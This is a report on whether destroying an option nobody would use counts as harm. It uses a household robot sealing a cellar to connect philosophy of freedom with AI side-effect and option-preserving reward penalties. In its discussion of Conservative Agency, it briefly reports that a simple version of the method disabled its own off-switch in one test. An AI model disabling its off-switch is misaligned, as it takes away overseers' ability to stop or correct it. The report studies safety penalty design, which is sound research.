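# Does losing an option nobody would use count as harm? The value of freedom and option-preserving penalties for AI

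## What it means to lose an option nobody would use

An AI system that carries out a task often changes more of the world than the task requires, and some of those changes remove options that people would otherwise have had. To discourage this, AI safety researchers have proposed an option-preserving penalty, which the designer subtracts from the system's reward (the numerical score it is designed to maximise) when its action makes future outcomes or goals harder to reach. Such a penalty is easy to defend when the lost option was a good one, but harder to defend when nobody would have taken the option anyway. Political philosophers and economists were arguing about that second case decades before AI researchers proposed these penalties.

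Suppose a woman called Ana has a household robot that can save itself some effort by permanently sealing her cellar. Ana has five rooms, which she uses one at a time: a garden room, a library, a workshop, a store and the cellar. The store is bigger, drier and nearer than the cellar, and it is better for every purpose the cellar could serve. Ana has neither asked the robot to seal the cellar nor forbidden it. Should the robot incur any penalty for doing so?

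In this report, an option is something a person could do or bring about if she chose to, and her option set is all the mutually exclusive options open to her in a situation. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021), a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, describes option sets the same way. In a real house, a cellar takes the overflow from a full store, and the owner values having both. The words "one at a time" rule that out in the example, so the rooms are mutually exclusive options. Ana's option set has five members before the sealing and four after it. The missing one is a dominated option, meaning that every reasonable ranking of the rooms places it below another room in the same set, in this case always the store.

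### Why designers charge for lost options

If a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room, a robot that maximises the reward will give no weight to a vase in its path. The designer can add the vase to the reward, but there will always be other breakable things to add. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) looked for a more general solution in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In their scheme, the designer compares the state of the world after the robot acts with a baseline, often the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, and subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the difference. With that baseline, the robot isn't penalised if Ana's cellar floods by itself, because the flood would have happened anyway.

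The penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. A robot in a hurry will walk round the vase, because the few seconds it would save are worth less than the penalty for breaking it. A robot making an omelette will still break the eggs, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty. In Ana's house, the robot stands to save only a little effort, so having even a very small penalty rather than none could decide whether the cellar stays open.

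*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) measures damage in lost options, rather than in, say, the number of objects moved, because we may later want other things done in the same place. Once the vase is broken, nobody can ask the robot to put flowers in it. The designer does not know what the later tasks will be, so the method considers every state of the world that someone might want to reach and weights them equally.

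*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses a different worry, that the designer has specified the wrong reward. Designers can correct a reward after they see a mistake, but the correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked the machine it was supposed to look after. The paper proposes keeping the robot able to pursue a range of other objectives, even randomly chosen ones, because an action that damages many of these will probably damage the right one too. In small simulated worlds, five random objectives were enough to produce cautious behaviour, though the simplest version of the method still disabled its own off-switch in one test. The argument depends on most goals suffering from the same kinds of damage. Whether it also applies to an option that serves no sensible goal is a separate question.

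AI agents can now do irreversible damage outside simulations. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a harmful sentence, which a filter can catch before anyone reads it, with a file that an AI agent has deleted or a payment it has made.

Other researchers have moved from the robot's abilities to people's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes work on assistants that widen the range of futures a person can reach without trying to infer which one she wants. It warns that helping one person this way can narrow the futures of someone else nearby. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reward a system for people's capability to attain a wide range of *possible* goals. They do not assume that the system can learn people's actual goals, since goals change and behaviour may not reveal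 them. They also object that earlier penalties measured the options an action closes off to the agent. This could matter in Ana's house if the robot sealed the cellar with a slab that it could lift and she could not. Such a penalty would be close to zero, even though Ana, whose options are at issue here, would have lost the room.

### Kinds of value

Closing the cellar may be a loss even if nobody would use it, because the value of being free to do something can differ from the value of doing it. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, uses the case of a non-smoker who thinks smoking is bad and still values the fact that it is up to her whether she smokes. Perhaps Ana's freedom to use the cellar has no value of this sort, but the fact that using it would do her no good doesn't prove that.

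What sort of value might the freedom have? Two distinctions help, and people often run them together.

Freedom has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. A second distinction is between specific and non-specific value. Specific value is the value of being free to do one particular thing, such as using the workshop. Non-specific value, which some philosophers call content-independent value, is the value of having freedom, whatever it is freedom to do. The philosopher Ian Carter, who introduced the term, told Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, that if freedom has non-specific value, the worth of a set of freedoms must depend partly on how much freedom the set contains, not only on what each freedom is good for.

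Money shows that the two distinctions are independent. As Cote remarks, money is surely valuable only for what it can get us, yet people want more of it without a particular purchase in mind. Its value is both instrumental and non-specific. So two common inferences fail. If freedom is not valuable for its own sake, it does not follow that we should care only about particular freedoms. Nor does wanting options with no definite use in mind show that people value freedom for its own sake, since they may want options the way they want savings.

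Something can also have constitutive value, which means that it is valuable as a necessary part of a good, rather than for its own sake or for what it leads to. Boccacci gives the example of free speech, which is part of what it is to have the status of a free citizen, rather than a cause of that status in the way that exercise causes fitness. Many philosophers think that options are part of autonomy in a similar way, because a life is not of your own making unless you had a reasonable range of other lives to choose from. Others think that options only help people to become autonomous, which would make their value instrumental. One way to tell the two views apart is to ask whether a person could, even in principle, reach the same good without the options, since they would then be only a means to it.

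Each kind of value can attach to a particular freedom or to freedom in general:

| | Specific | Non-specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental** | Ana values the workshop because she can build furniture in it | Ana values having several rooms because she does not know what she will want to do |
| **Intrinsic** | Ana values for its own sake being the one who decides what she reads in the library | Ana values for its own sake having more rooms to choose from |
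| **Constitutive** | Free speech is part of being a free citizen | A wide enough choice of how to live is part of an autonomous life |

The example is designed to rule out only one of these kinds of value for the cellar. The store is better for any purpose Ana might have had for the cellar, so the cellar has no specific instrumental value for her while the store is there. Whether it has the other kinds of value is open to argument.

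### Three readings of "nobody would use it"

The phrase "an option nobody would use" can mean at least three things, and a robot that acted on the wrong meaning could do a lot of harm.

The claim that nobody would use an option can be a prediction about one person, such as that Ana will not use the cellar. But if Ana never reads, the robot can also predict that she will not use the library, and the same reasoning would let it seal a room that many people in her position would be glad to have. The prediction also requires knowing what Ana wants now and what she will keep wanting, which designers of these penalties say they don't know.

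At the other extreme, the phrase can mean that no possible goal would put this room first. Read this way, it almost never applies. Leaving ties aside, there are 120 ways to rank five rooms, and the cellar comes first in 24 of them, as often as the library does. Someone could conceivably prefer the damp cellar to every other room. This reading matters because some penalties in effect adopt it. Every penalty based on possible goals needs goal weights, which are numbers that set how much each goal counts when the designer assesses a lost option. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method weights all goal states equally. A penalty of that form cannot treat the cellar as unused, because some of the goal states it counts require an open cellar.

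A claim about reasonable goals lies between these. Cote traces it to a test that Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. The test sets aside Ana's own tastes and considers all the rankings that a person in her situation could reasonably have, given what we know about human desires in general. An option fails only if none of those rankings places it above the alternatives. The library therefore passes easily, even if Ana herself never opens a book.

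"Reasonable" has to mean more than "consistent" here. Cote takes from Derek Parfit the example of a person who minds pain on Tuesdays more than pain on Wednesdays. His preferences may be consistent, but we cannot make sense of what he cares about. If consistency were enough, the lover of damp rooms would count as reasonable too, and the test would be the same as the claim about every possible goal. The stronger notion requires somebody to judge which goals are intelligible, and Carter doubts that anybody is in a position to do so.

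Even so, this reading isolates the interesting case. From here on, bare option loss means the loss of an option that no plausible goal would have led anyone to use. A goal is plausible if a reasonable person in that situation could have it. "Anyone" includes Ana's guests and whoever owns the house after her, since a permanent seal lasts longer than her plans.

The definition is stricter than it may look. The example assumes there is no plausible goal for which the cellar is the best option, so a reader who objects that wine keeps best somewhere cool and damp has changed the example. In an actual house, it would be hard to be sure that no such goal exists.

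Whether a loss is bare also depends on the other options. If the store might burn down, the cellar is a spare that many sensible people would use after a fire. The example assumes that the store stays available, to separate uncertainty about the house from uncertainty about what people want.

An option also does not have to be dominated, as the cellar is, for its loss to be bare. Suppose there were a sixth room that was second best for reading, carpentry and everything else. No single room beats it for every purpose, so none dominates it. Yet nobody with a definite purpose would pick it while the better rooms are free. The cellar is the clearer example because a single room is better than it for everything.

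There are three main positions on whether a loss of this kind should count. Carter and others hold that freedom is valuable as such, so Ana loses something when her options go from five to four, whatever the fifth was good for. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka hold that only particular options matter, so she loses something when a room is sealed only if the freedom to use that room was valuable. A third position, closer to the reason that designers of AI penalties usually give, is that options matter because we do not know what people will want. On this view, the size of the loss from sealing the cellar depends on the chance that someone will come to have a use for it.

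## The case that freedom is valuable as such

People argue about whether citizens should have more freedom, equal freedom, or the most extensive freedom that everyone can share. Carter noticed that people who argue this way assume both that freedom is good and that it comes in amounts, and that few philosophers had asked how the two assumptions fit together. Carter (1999) answered this question in *A Measure of Freedom*, four years after defending the same position in an article, *The independent value of freedom*.

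### Why valuing freedom requires a measure of it

Carter's central argument moves from a claim about value to a claim about measurement. He explained to Costella how its parts fit together, and they can be set out as steps:

1. Freedom is valuable as such, which means that it has non-specific value.
2. Set aside everything that a collection of freedoms is worth because of those particular things. What can still make one collection more valuable than another is how much freedom it contains.
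3. So anyone who values freedom as such needs some notion of a person's overall freedom, meaning a total of some kind over her freedoms to do particular things.
4. If better options counted for more in that total, it would only tell us how good the options are. We could have said that by listing them and their merits, without mentioning freedom in general.
5. So a measure of overall freedom must ignore how good the options are.

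Step 4 is based on a point made by Carter's opponents, Dworkin and Kymlicka. They argued that talk of overall freedom is redundant because the value of particular freedoms already explains everything that overall freedom is meant to explain. Carter agrees that it is redundant if we measure overall freedom by weighting options by their value, but he thinks they were wrong to consider only that kind of measure.

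He has a further reason for keeping value out of the definition of freedom. Liberals want to use freedom to judge other things, for instance by arguing that private property is better for freedom than communal property. They cannot argue this way if they have already defined freedom as the absence of violations of property rights. Similarly, if we define Ana's freedom to include only worthwhile options, we can't then cite her lost freedom as a reason for thinking the cellar was worth keeping.

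The argument depends on step 1, and someone who thinks freedom is good only for the particular things it gets us can reject that step while accepting steps 2 to 5. Step 2 also requires a broad sense of "how much". Two people with the same number of options might differ in how varied or secure those options are, and a defender of the argument has to treat these as differences in how much freedom they have or explain why they don't matter.

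Robert Sugden agrees with Carter that opportunity has something like non-specific value, but he thinks nobody can measure it, because every way of dividing up and counting actions reflects somebody's values. Carter replied, in the interview with Costella, by distinguishing value-free definitions from value-independent ones. A definition is value-free if it contains no ethical terms, and value-independent if it can also be justified without ethical considerations. Carter claims only that the measure of freedom should be value-free. For example, an estate agent may describe flats by floor area because people need room to live in. That reason appeals to what matters to people, but "forty square metres" is still not a value judgement.

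I think this reply works, though it concedes something.

 

People still use their values to choose what to measure, and counting rooms will give a different figure for Ana's loss than measuring floor area.

### The released prisoner

One of Carter's arguments for step 1 uses an example from Isaiah Berlin. A prisoner is unexpectedly told that he can go, and he is overjoyed. As Cote reports the argument, we can explain his joy by supposing that he wanted to be free and now believes he can do a great many things, without supposing that he has any particular one in mind. The same explanation applies to the joy of a people that has just overthrown its oppressors.

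The prisoner is probably glad partly because he gains many particular things at once, such as seeing his children and choosing his own meals. But he would presumably still have been glad to leave if the governor had let his family visit every day and sent in whatever food he liked. A sceptic who attributes his gladness only to particular benefits has trouble explaining this.

So the example gives some support to the claim that people value freedom non-specifically. It is weaker evidence that freedom has intrinsic value, because the prisoner may want options the way people want money, as a means to other things. It also provides little evidence about the cellar. Release gives the prisoner thousands of options, many of which he will want to use, and he would have been just as happy if one cellar in his home town had been locked.

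Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, describes a case closer to that of an unused option, though he then argues against the conclusion Carter's supporters would draw from it. Vasilij and Rose are both contented communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where that is the only life open to him. Rose lives in New York and has ten lives open to her, but the nine besides communism are neither good nor bad, and she also lives as a communist. Many people judge that Rose has the better life. Both take the same valuable option, and the only difference in the example is that Rose has nine others she does not use, so if her life is better, those unused options must be the reason.

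Rose's case is better evidence for intrinsic value than the prisoner's joy, since her extra options do not get her anything. But it compares having a choice with having none, whereas Ana goes from five rooms to four. One could agree that Rose's life is better and still think that two or three options would have been enough.

Pellegrino's own objection is that valuing freedom in this way gives absurd results when there are many options. Suppose a good option is worth 100 points for what it is, and every option, good or not, adds one point of freedom. A person with 102 valueless options then has 102 points and counts as better off than a person whose only option is the good one, who has 101. Pellegrino calls this the "liberal repugnant conclusion".

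He also complains that counting freedom wipes out the value of the options themselves. Carter can answer that complaint, because he told Costella that both kinds of value matter, so a small set with a good option can beat a slightly larger set without one. The case of the 102 options is harder to answer. The natural reply is that each further option adds less freedom-value than the one before, and that the total never reaches the value of one good option. Carter's argument allows this, but it would leave the fifth room with some value, perhaps very little.

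### Freedom as part of autonomy

Carter's other main argument concerns autonomy. He takes from the philosopher Lawrence Crocker the idea that freedom is necessary for, but does not cause, a valuable capacity that Crocker calls "the autonomy complex". People exercise this capacity when they take risks, stick to a principle, make a sacrifice or admit a mistake, and it can be valuable even when what they do turns out badly. Carter adds that people can do these things in pursuit of any aim, so autonomy requires freedom in general, which no list of particular freedoms could replace. Joseph Raz, among other philosophers, treats options as part of an autonomous life, and he requires at least an "adequate range" of them.

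If this is right, and if autonomy is good for its own sake, then freedom has constitutive value, but it does not follow that freedom has intrinsic value. Rose's case can be read the same way, since her life may seem better than Vasilij's only because it is more autonomous. The cases of the prisoner and Rose could support intrinsic value if we had grounds for setting aside the other explanations.

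Raz's "adequate range" sounds like a threshold for autonomy. If four rooms, together with everything else in Ana's life, give her an adequate range, losing the cellar doesn't make her any less autonomous. Crocker's list does not help much either, because she can still take risks and admit mistakes in a house with four rooms. To show that she loses something, a defender of Carter has to add that autonomy comes in degrees and that every further option increases it. Thomas Hurka offers one version of this view, in which the more alternatives a person has turned down, the more fully she is the author of her life.

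Carter gives two more arguments, one from our ignorance of what we will want and one from liberal neutrality about how to live, but these mostly concern what freedom is good for.

### Counting what Ana is free to do

Carter builds his measure on a formula that the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed in 1983. A person's freedom is

F / (F + U)

where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents her from doing and U is the number that others do prevent. If we count using each room as one action, and ignore the rest of Ana's life, the results are as follows:

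| Situation | F | U | F / (F + U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five rooms open | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cellar sealed | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Library sealed | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cellar and library sealed | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Only one room open | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

Sealing the cellar reduces Ana's freedom as much as sealing the library does. Her preferences make no difference, which Carter regards as a merit. On the view of justice he shares with Steiner, freedom is a relation between people that concerns what they stop one another from doing, not what they want.

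The formula measures the share of actions left open, whereas a counting rule ranks option sets by the number of options in them. If Ana builds a sixth room, a counting rule ranks her new option set higher, but Steiner's ratio stays at 1 because six out of six is the same share as five out of five. The ratio also stays at 1 if the cellar floods by itself, because nobody has prevented her from using it and U is still zero. An AI penalty with inaction as its baseline also ignores the flood, but it does so because the cellar would have flooded even if the AI had done nothing.

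Cote objects that the formula can give different scores to people who have no choice at all. If somebody confines Ana to one of her five rooms and her neighbour to one of ten, Ana scores 0.2 and the neighbour 0.1. Cote grants that the neighbour has lost more, but thinks it obvious that the two are now equally unfree. He also points out that many other formulas rise with F and fall with U, so wanting a measure that does this does not commit us to this particular fraction.

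Carter accepts the fraction but not the simple count. A driver who moves an arm may also be extending it out of the window and signaling a turn. If each description is a separate action, the number of actions may be infinite. Carter therefore follows Donald Davidson in treating these as one action under several descriptions. He weights each action by how much space and time it takes up, including the events it foreseeably causes. If I can start an avalanche by clapping my hands and you cannot, my clap counts for more than yours. Where two actions would produce the same events, as when a man could fire the same shot with either hand, Carter counts the shared part only once. To keep the total finite, he divides space and time into small units, like the squares of a grid. He told Costella that he adds up the sets of actions a person could expect to perform together, rather than single actions,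 since people do many things in combination.

This refined measure weights each room by its size and ignores its use, so a large empty barn would represent more freedom than a small library. Nobody could calculate such a total for a real person, so Carter suggests rough indicators, including the market value of what the person owns. That indicator fits awkwardly with the theory, because prices reflect the judgements of quality that the measure was designed to leave out. Buyers pay less for a damp cellar than for a dry storeroom because the cellar is less useful to them.

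### Should better options count for more?

Many people will feel that a measure of freedom is mistaken if it treats a cellar the same as a library. Philosophers who agree with Carter that freedom is valuable as such have tried to accommodate this intuition in different ways.

Like Carter, Matthew Kramer starts from the physical extent of the actions open to a person. He then applies what he calls evaluative multipliers, so that some freedoms count for more than others of the same size. The multipliers can be based only on values that freedom in general serves or is part of, such as autonomy. The library could have a high multiplier because reading helps a person run her own life, but not merely because Ana loves novels.

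Carter told Costella that he has never seen how the restriction helps. The library's multiplier still depends on the value of being free to use the library in particular, which is specific value whichever ultimate values we use to assess it. Carter doesn't object to measuring specific value, but he thinks a combined figure hides how much freedom a person has. Suppose a robot's designer learns only that an action would lower Ana's combined figure by three units. The designer can't tell whether the robot would close one precious room or three useless ones, and she might have good reason to treat the two differently.

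Another argument against Carter starts from his own premises. Suppose that freedom matters as such because nobody can be an agent without it. Agents deliberate, and people deliberate about options in the light of their values and motives. Ana would have to deliberate to choose between a library and a workshop, but not to choose among five identical cellars in different parts of the garden. On this argument, a measure of freedom has to take account of how options bear on the things people deliberate about, so it cannot be value-free.

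Carter can reply that similar actions often overlap in space and time, so his measure gives them less weight. But the five cellars don't overlap. A better reply is that the argument shows only that options have to differ from one another, not that they have to be good. Cote thinks we can measure difference without making value judgements, for example by asking how likely people are to prefer one option to the other. This would account for the five cellars, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks an option has to be worth considering before it can contribute to agency.

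Cote's solution is to separate how much freedom a person has from how valuable that freedom is as freedom. Carter thinks the first determines the second. Cote agrees with Carter that the quality of a person's options doesn't affect how much freedom they have. He argues that people disagree about whether more freedom is better, and that a measure giving more weight to good options would settle the disagreement by definition. But he thinks quality does affect how valuable the freedom is, even apart from what the person can get with it.

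Cote measures an option's quality by how far having it makes it fair for others to hold a person responsible for what she chooses instead. If a man tells a white lie because the only alternative was a broken arm, we excuse him. We would not excuse him for the lie, or for anything worse, if the alternative was a free holiday in New Zealand, so the holiday is an option of the highest quality and the broken arm is a poor one. Cote thinks this matters because being responsible for one's own life is part of living well. He calls this value intrinsic, though by the definitions used here it looks closer to constitutive value.

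Carter could raise the same objection against Cote that he raises against Kramer, because an option's quality still depends on which option it is. The objection is less serious for Cote, who reports the amount of freedom separately.

### What each view implies for the cellar

Under Steiner's formula, Ana's freedom falls from 1 to 0.8, as it would if the robot sealed any other room. Carter would agree that she loses freedom, but he would measure the loss by the physical extent of what she could have done in the cellar. He could also accept that she loses nothing of specific value. The robot would then need some reason to seal the room, but a modest one might be enough.

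For Kramer, how much freedom Ana loses depends on the sealed room's multiplier. Suppose the rooms are the same size, and the cellar has a multiplier of 1 and the others a multiplier of 2, for a total of 9. Sealing the cellar then removes 1/9 of Ana's freedom, which is half as much as sealing the library removes. Sealing the cellar removes none of her freedom only if its multiplier is zero.

The argument from agency gives the least support for keeping the cellar open. No plausible goal gives anyone a reason to choose the cellar, so it offers Ana almost nothing to deliberate about. Someone who accepts this argument could consistently let the robot seal the cellar without any penalty.

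The cellar has the highest quality in Cote's sense, however much worse it is than the store, because wronging somebody would not be excused even if it were the only way to avoid an afternoon in a damp room. But the cellar adds little variety because it resembles the store. Cote measures the extent of freedom by a number for variety, D, which can be scaled so that a single option scores 1. He calculates the value of the freedom by multiplying (D − 1) by the sum of the options' qualities, each of which lies between 0 and 1.

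Suppose each of the other four rooms adds 1 to D, the cellar adds only 0.2, and every room has a quality of 1. With all the rooms open, D is 4.2 and the value is 3.2 × 5 = 16. Without the cellar, D is 4 and the value is 3 × 4 = 12. Without the library, D is 3.2 and the value is 2.2 × 4 = 8.8. Losing the cellar matters less than losing the library, but it still takes away a quarter of the value of Ana's freedom over these rooms.

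That loss seems too large for a room so similar to another. Even if the cellar were practically a copy of the store and added nothing to D, sealing it would reduce the value from 15 to 12, because the formula counts the quality of every option in full, however similar the options are. This is hard to reconcile with Cote's reason for measuring variety, which was that an option almost identical to one we already have adds almost nothing.

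## The case that only particular options matter

Ronald Dworkin and Kymlicka would see no need for these formulas. They think that once we know what Ana could do in each room and what that would be worth, we learn nothing more by measuring her overall freedom. On their view, the robot should be careful with the library because reading matters, but it can seal the cellar because the store already offers everything in the cellar worth having.

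### No right to drive up Lexington Avenue

Dworkin put the point in terms of rights. In *Taking Rights Seriously*, he called the idea of a general right to liberty "untenable and incoherent". His example, quoted in a hostile review in the magazine *Reason*, is that he has no political right to drive up Lexington Avenue, a one-way street. In Dworkin's sense of the word, a government may not override a right just because the public would gain a little. Slightly better traffic is enough to justify the one-way rule, so drivers have no right against it. A general right to liberty would include a right to drive up Lexington Avenue, so Dworkin concluded that there is no general right to liberty.

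Dworkin still believed in rights to particular liberties. He derived them from a right to equal concern and respect, as *Does Ronald Dworkin Take Rights Seriously?* (1982) explains. A government that bans a religion because most voters despise it fails to treat the believers as equals, and we can conclude this without measuring anyone's total liberty.

This argument is about rights, and something can be worth a little even if nobody has a right to it. A driver who has to go round the block loses something, though the city may have been right to make her do it. An option-preserving penalty only discourages an action, so it doesn't depend on anyone having a right to the option. Showing that the penalty for the cellar should be zero also requires the claim that overall freedom is redundant.

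Suppose we measure Ana's freedom by giving 4 points each to the garden room, the library and the workshop, 3 to the store and 0 to the cellar, for a total of 15. Sealing the library lowers the total to 11. If we say this is bad because it removes 4 points of freedom, we are only repeating that the library was worth 4 points.

As Carter told Costella, the redundancy comes from considering only measures that weight options by value. A plain count of rooms falls from five to four when the robot seals the library, and nobody could work that out from the library's value alone.

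This answer removes an objection but gives no reason to care about the number of options. Someone who knew the value of Ana's rooms still couldn't work out how many have blue walls, and that number doesn't matter. Carter needs his other arguments, such as the one from autonomy, to show that the number of options does matter.

Carter, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom* (1995), also charged most of the recent accounts with inconsistency. On these accounts, other goods affect how free a person is overall, but not whether she is free to do a particular thing. Nobody would say that damp makes Ana unfree to enter the cellar, so why should it make her less free overall? This is awkward for anyone who wants a measure of freedom weighted by value. Dworkin and Kymlicka can avoid it by giving up the idea of overall freedom and talking only about particular freedoms and what they are worth.

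Kymlicka also argues that people value choice for the sake of the things they choose. If choosing were valuable for its own sake, a life with more choices would be better, yet someone who has chosen a new spouse five times does not seem to have a better life than someone who has been happy with the first. Carter replies by separating choosing from having a choice. According to Pellegrino, Carter thinks it can be good to have the choice of doing something even if doing it would be bad. The happily married person has a choice as long as she could leave. The reply is sound, and it matters for the cellar because Ana never uses that option and would lose only the possibility of using it.

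### Traffic lights and religion

Kymlicka considers measures of freedom weighted by value, as well as a "neutral" definition, which ignores how important each freedom is. The best-known argument against that kind of definition is in Charles Taylor's essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), which is about theories that define freedom only as independence from interference by others.

Taylor compared Britain with Albania, which had few traffic lights but whose communist government had banned religion. Only some people want to worship, and not many times a day, while London's many lights stop nearly everybody who travels across the city. If we count the acts that each government prevents, Albania may be the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, because religion matters to people in a way that crossing a junction half a minute sooner does not.

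Someone who measures freedom by counting can include combinations of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a premise, used by Carter and others, that a person's freedom depends on how many combinations of actions other people prevent, as well as how many single actions. A ban on religion rules out every plan of life that includes worship. A red light leaves nearly every plan of life possible after a short wait. But it also rules out every combination that includes crossing at that moment, and there are a great many of these if we divide time finely enough. So this count favours Britain only if we choose the units carefully.

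Even a count that favoured Britain might do so for the wrong reason. One law might forbid people to pray in a certain hall for an hour each week, and another might forbid them to stand there in silence thinking about nothing. The two laws could prevent the same amount of behaviour, but the ban on prayer would still be much worse.

Carter can accept this, since he cares about specific value too. He can say that the ban on prayer takes away more specific value, while both laws take away the same amount of freedom. Taylor's example defeats the view that only the extent of freedom matters, but it doesn't show that extent doesn't matter at all. More red lights would make drivers a little less free even if each light had a good justification.

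### What an extra option can cost

In "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), Gerald Dworkin, a different philosopher from Ronald, asked whether people are always better off with more options. The Pomona College course notes *Dworkin on Choice* set out the assumption he attacked, which is that an extra option cannot make you worse off, because you gain from it if you want it and can ignore it if you don't.

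But an option can burden someone who never uses it. It takes time to find out what the options are and to compare them. An option can also make a person vulnerable, since robbers have more reason to threaten a night clerk who can open the safe. Another of Gerald Dworkin's examples is prenatal testing. Once parents can find out that a fetus has Down's syndrome and can legally end the pregnancy, having a child with the condition becomes more a matter of choice than it used to be. Other people may now expect parents to justify that choice, or blame them for it, even if the parents would never have considered an abortion. The parents cannot return to the earlier situation by declining the new option.

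These cases show that an option can do more harm than good, but not that freedom lacks value of its own. As Cote puts it, if freedom is valuable in itself, more of it is always better, other things being equal, and in each of these cases other things are not equal. Carter himself accepts that freedom may have general drawbacks.

Philosophers also disagree about how common such costs are. Some political philosophers think expanding people's choices is worthwhile only up to some level. *Do we have too much choice* concludes that none of the arguments for that position works, and that psychological evidence and social trends, if anything, give more support to the optimistic view that further increases would be good.

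Ana's cellar imposes hardly any burdens of this kind. She doesn't need to think about whether to use it, because the store is always better, and nobody will blame her for not using it. The robot's only reason to seal the room, if it has one, is to save effort.

A case from the philosopher Giuliano Pontara challenges the view that only particular options matter. Suppose a person can either choose freely among several good options, the best of which is worth 100 points, or be forced to take a single option worth 101. Someone who cares only about particular options should prefer the forced one, but many people would keep the choice.

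They may have this preference because they doubt anyone could know the forced option is better, or because they would resent whoever forced it on them, but the preference seems reasonable even without those reasons. Ronald Dworkin and Kymlicka could explain it by saying that running your own life is one of the particular things that matter. That is plausible, though it gives a choice some value that no single option accounts for. We also learn little from it about the cellar, since Ana still has a choice in a house with four rooms.

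### Pellegrino's argument from three lives

Pellegrino agrees with Ronald Dworkin that freedom adds no value of its own, but he takes the intuitions on Carter's side more seriously. He begins with Vasilij and Rose, the two contented communists, and sets out how their case seems to support Carter:

1. Rose's life is better than Vasilij's.
2. Both of them have the same valuable option, and Rose's nine others are neither good nor bad.
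3. Two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way, and the relevant difference here is that Rose is freer.
4. When a feature makes something better, it does so by adding value of its own.
5. So Rose's freedom adds value that does not come from the value of her options.

Pellegrino accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. Before explaining why, he argues that the conclusion leads to bad results elsewhere.

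His second case compares three men, Ludwig, Franz and Wolfgang. Ludwig has played the piano brilliantly since he was five, but he never chose to, and he cannot imagine living any other way. Franz, the son of poor peasants, came late to the violin and is less gifted, but he chose music and became an acclaimed performer. Wolfgang has freely pursued one bizarre enterprise after another, failed at all of them and now lives on welfare. Pellegrino thinks Franz has the best life, Ludwig the next best and Wolfgang the worst. He claims that anyone who gives freedom independent value must instead rank Franz and Wolfgang joint first, because both were free, and Ludwig last.

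That follows only if nothing but freedom counts. Suppose we give Ludwig 100 points for his achievements, Franz 80 and Wolfgang none, and then add 30 points each to Franz and Wolfgang for their freedom. Franz now has 110, Ludwig 100 and Wolfgang 30, which is the order Pellegrino wants.

But he also thinks Wolfgang's life is the worst *because* Wolfgang was free, whereas adding points for freedom can only make it better. We can test this by comparing Wolfgang with someone who had the same failures without any choice, perhaps because a domineering father pushed him into each enterprise. It is far from obvious that the son's life is better than Wolfgang's. We would blame Wolfgang more for how things turned out, but we can hold him more responsible without thinking his life went worse.

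### Does counting options swamp their value?

Pellegrino's "greediness objection" generalises the complaint. He compares sets of options in which only one option, *c*, has any value. Ranking these sets by size alone ignores that value, so a pair containing *c* ties with a pair of valueless options, and the set containing only *c* ranks below both.

The table compares that ranking with a simple sum, in which *c* is worth 100 points and every option, including *c*, adds one point of freedom.

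| Option set | Rank by number alone | Points when we add both values | Pellegrino's preferred rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and nine valueless options | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| *c* and one valueless option | joint 4 | 102 | 2 |
| *c* alone | 6 | 101 | 3 |
| Four valueless options | 2 | 4 | joint 4 |
| Three valueless options | 3 | 3 | joint 4 |
| Two valueless options | joint 4 | 2 | joint 4 |

The sum puts the top three sets in the order Pellegrino prefers. It differs from him only in ranking four valueless options above three, and three above two, as someone who values freedom as such would expect. So the objection is strong against a pure counting rule but weak against Carter, who counts both kinds of value. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, builds a formal model along similar lines, with an instrumental component based on people's preferences and a separate intrinsic component.

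### The liberal repugnant conclusion

Adding the two values does not answer Pellegrino's other main objection, the liberal repugnant conclusion. He named it after Derek Parfit's argument in population ethics, in which a huge number of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller number of very good ones. In Pellegrino's version, for any set of options that contains something valuable, some larger set of valueless options is better, as the 102 valueless options were better than the single good one. Even if the good option's value were raised to a million, a bigger set of valueless options would still be better.

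The argument needs the value of freedom to grow without limit. Suppose instead that *n* options have a freedom-value of

20 × (1 − 1/*n*)

A single option then has none, because it offers no choice. Each further option adds something, but the total never reaches 20.

| Number of options | Freedom-value | Loss from removing one option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.67 |
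| 5 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.22 |
| 102 | 19.8 | 0.002 |

Now *c* alone is worth 100 points, and no number of valueless options can match it. More freedom is still always better than less, as Carter believes. The formula is only an illustration, and any other formula that keeps rising towards a limit would have the same effect.

Pellegrino also considers bad options. On a stronger version of his conclusion, a large enough set of bad options would be better than a small set that includes a good one, and he is unsure whether Carter accepts this. Limiting the value of freedom helps here too, because if freedom can add at most 20 points, it cannot make up for options that are bad enough, however many there are.

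Even with the limit, a good option worth only 15 points loses to five valueless options, which total 16, so Pellegrino's conclusion still holds for anything worth less than 20. A defender of Carter could avoid this by treating freedom as a tie-breaker, which counts only between sets whose options are equally good. Rose's life would still be better than Vasilij's, but the forced option in Pontara's case would win by one point. With a limit of 20 instead, ten free options whose best is worth 100 total 118 and easily beat the forced option. Anyone who wants that result has to let freedom outweigh at least small differences in the quality of options, so some of what Pellegrino finds repugnant seems worth accepting.

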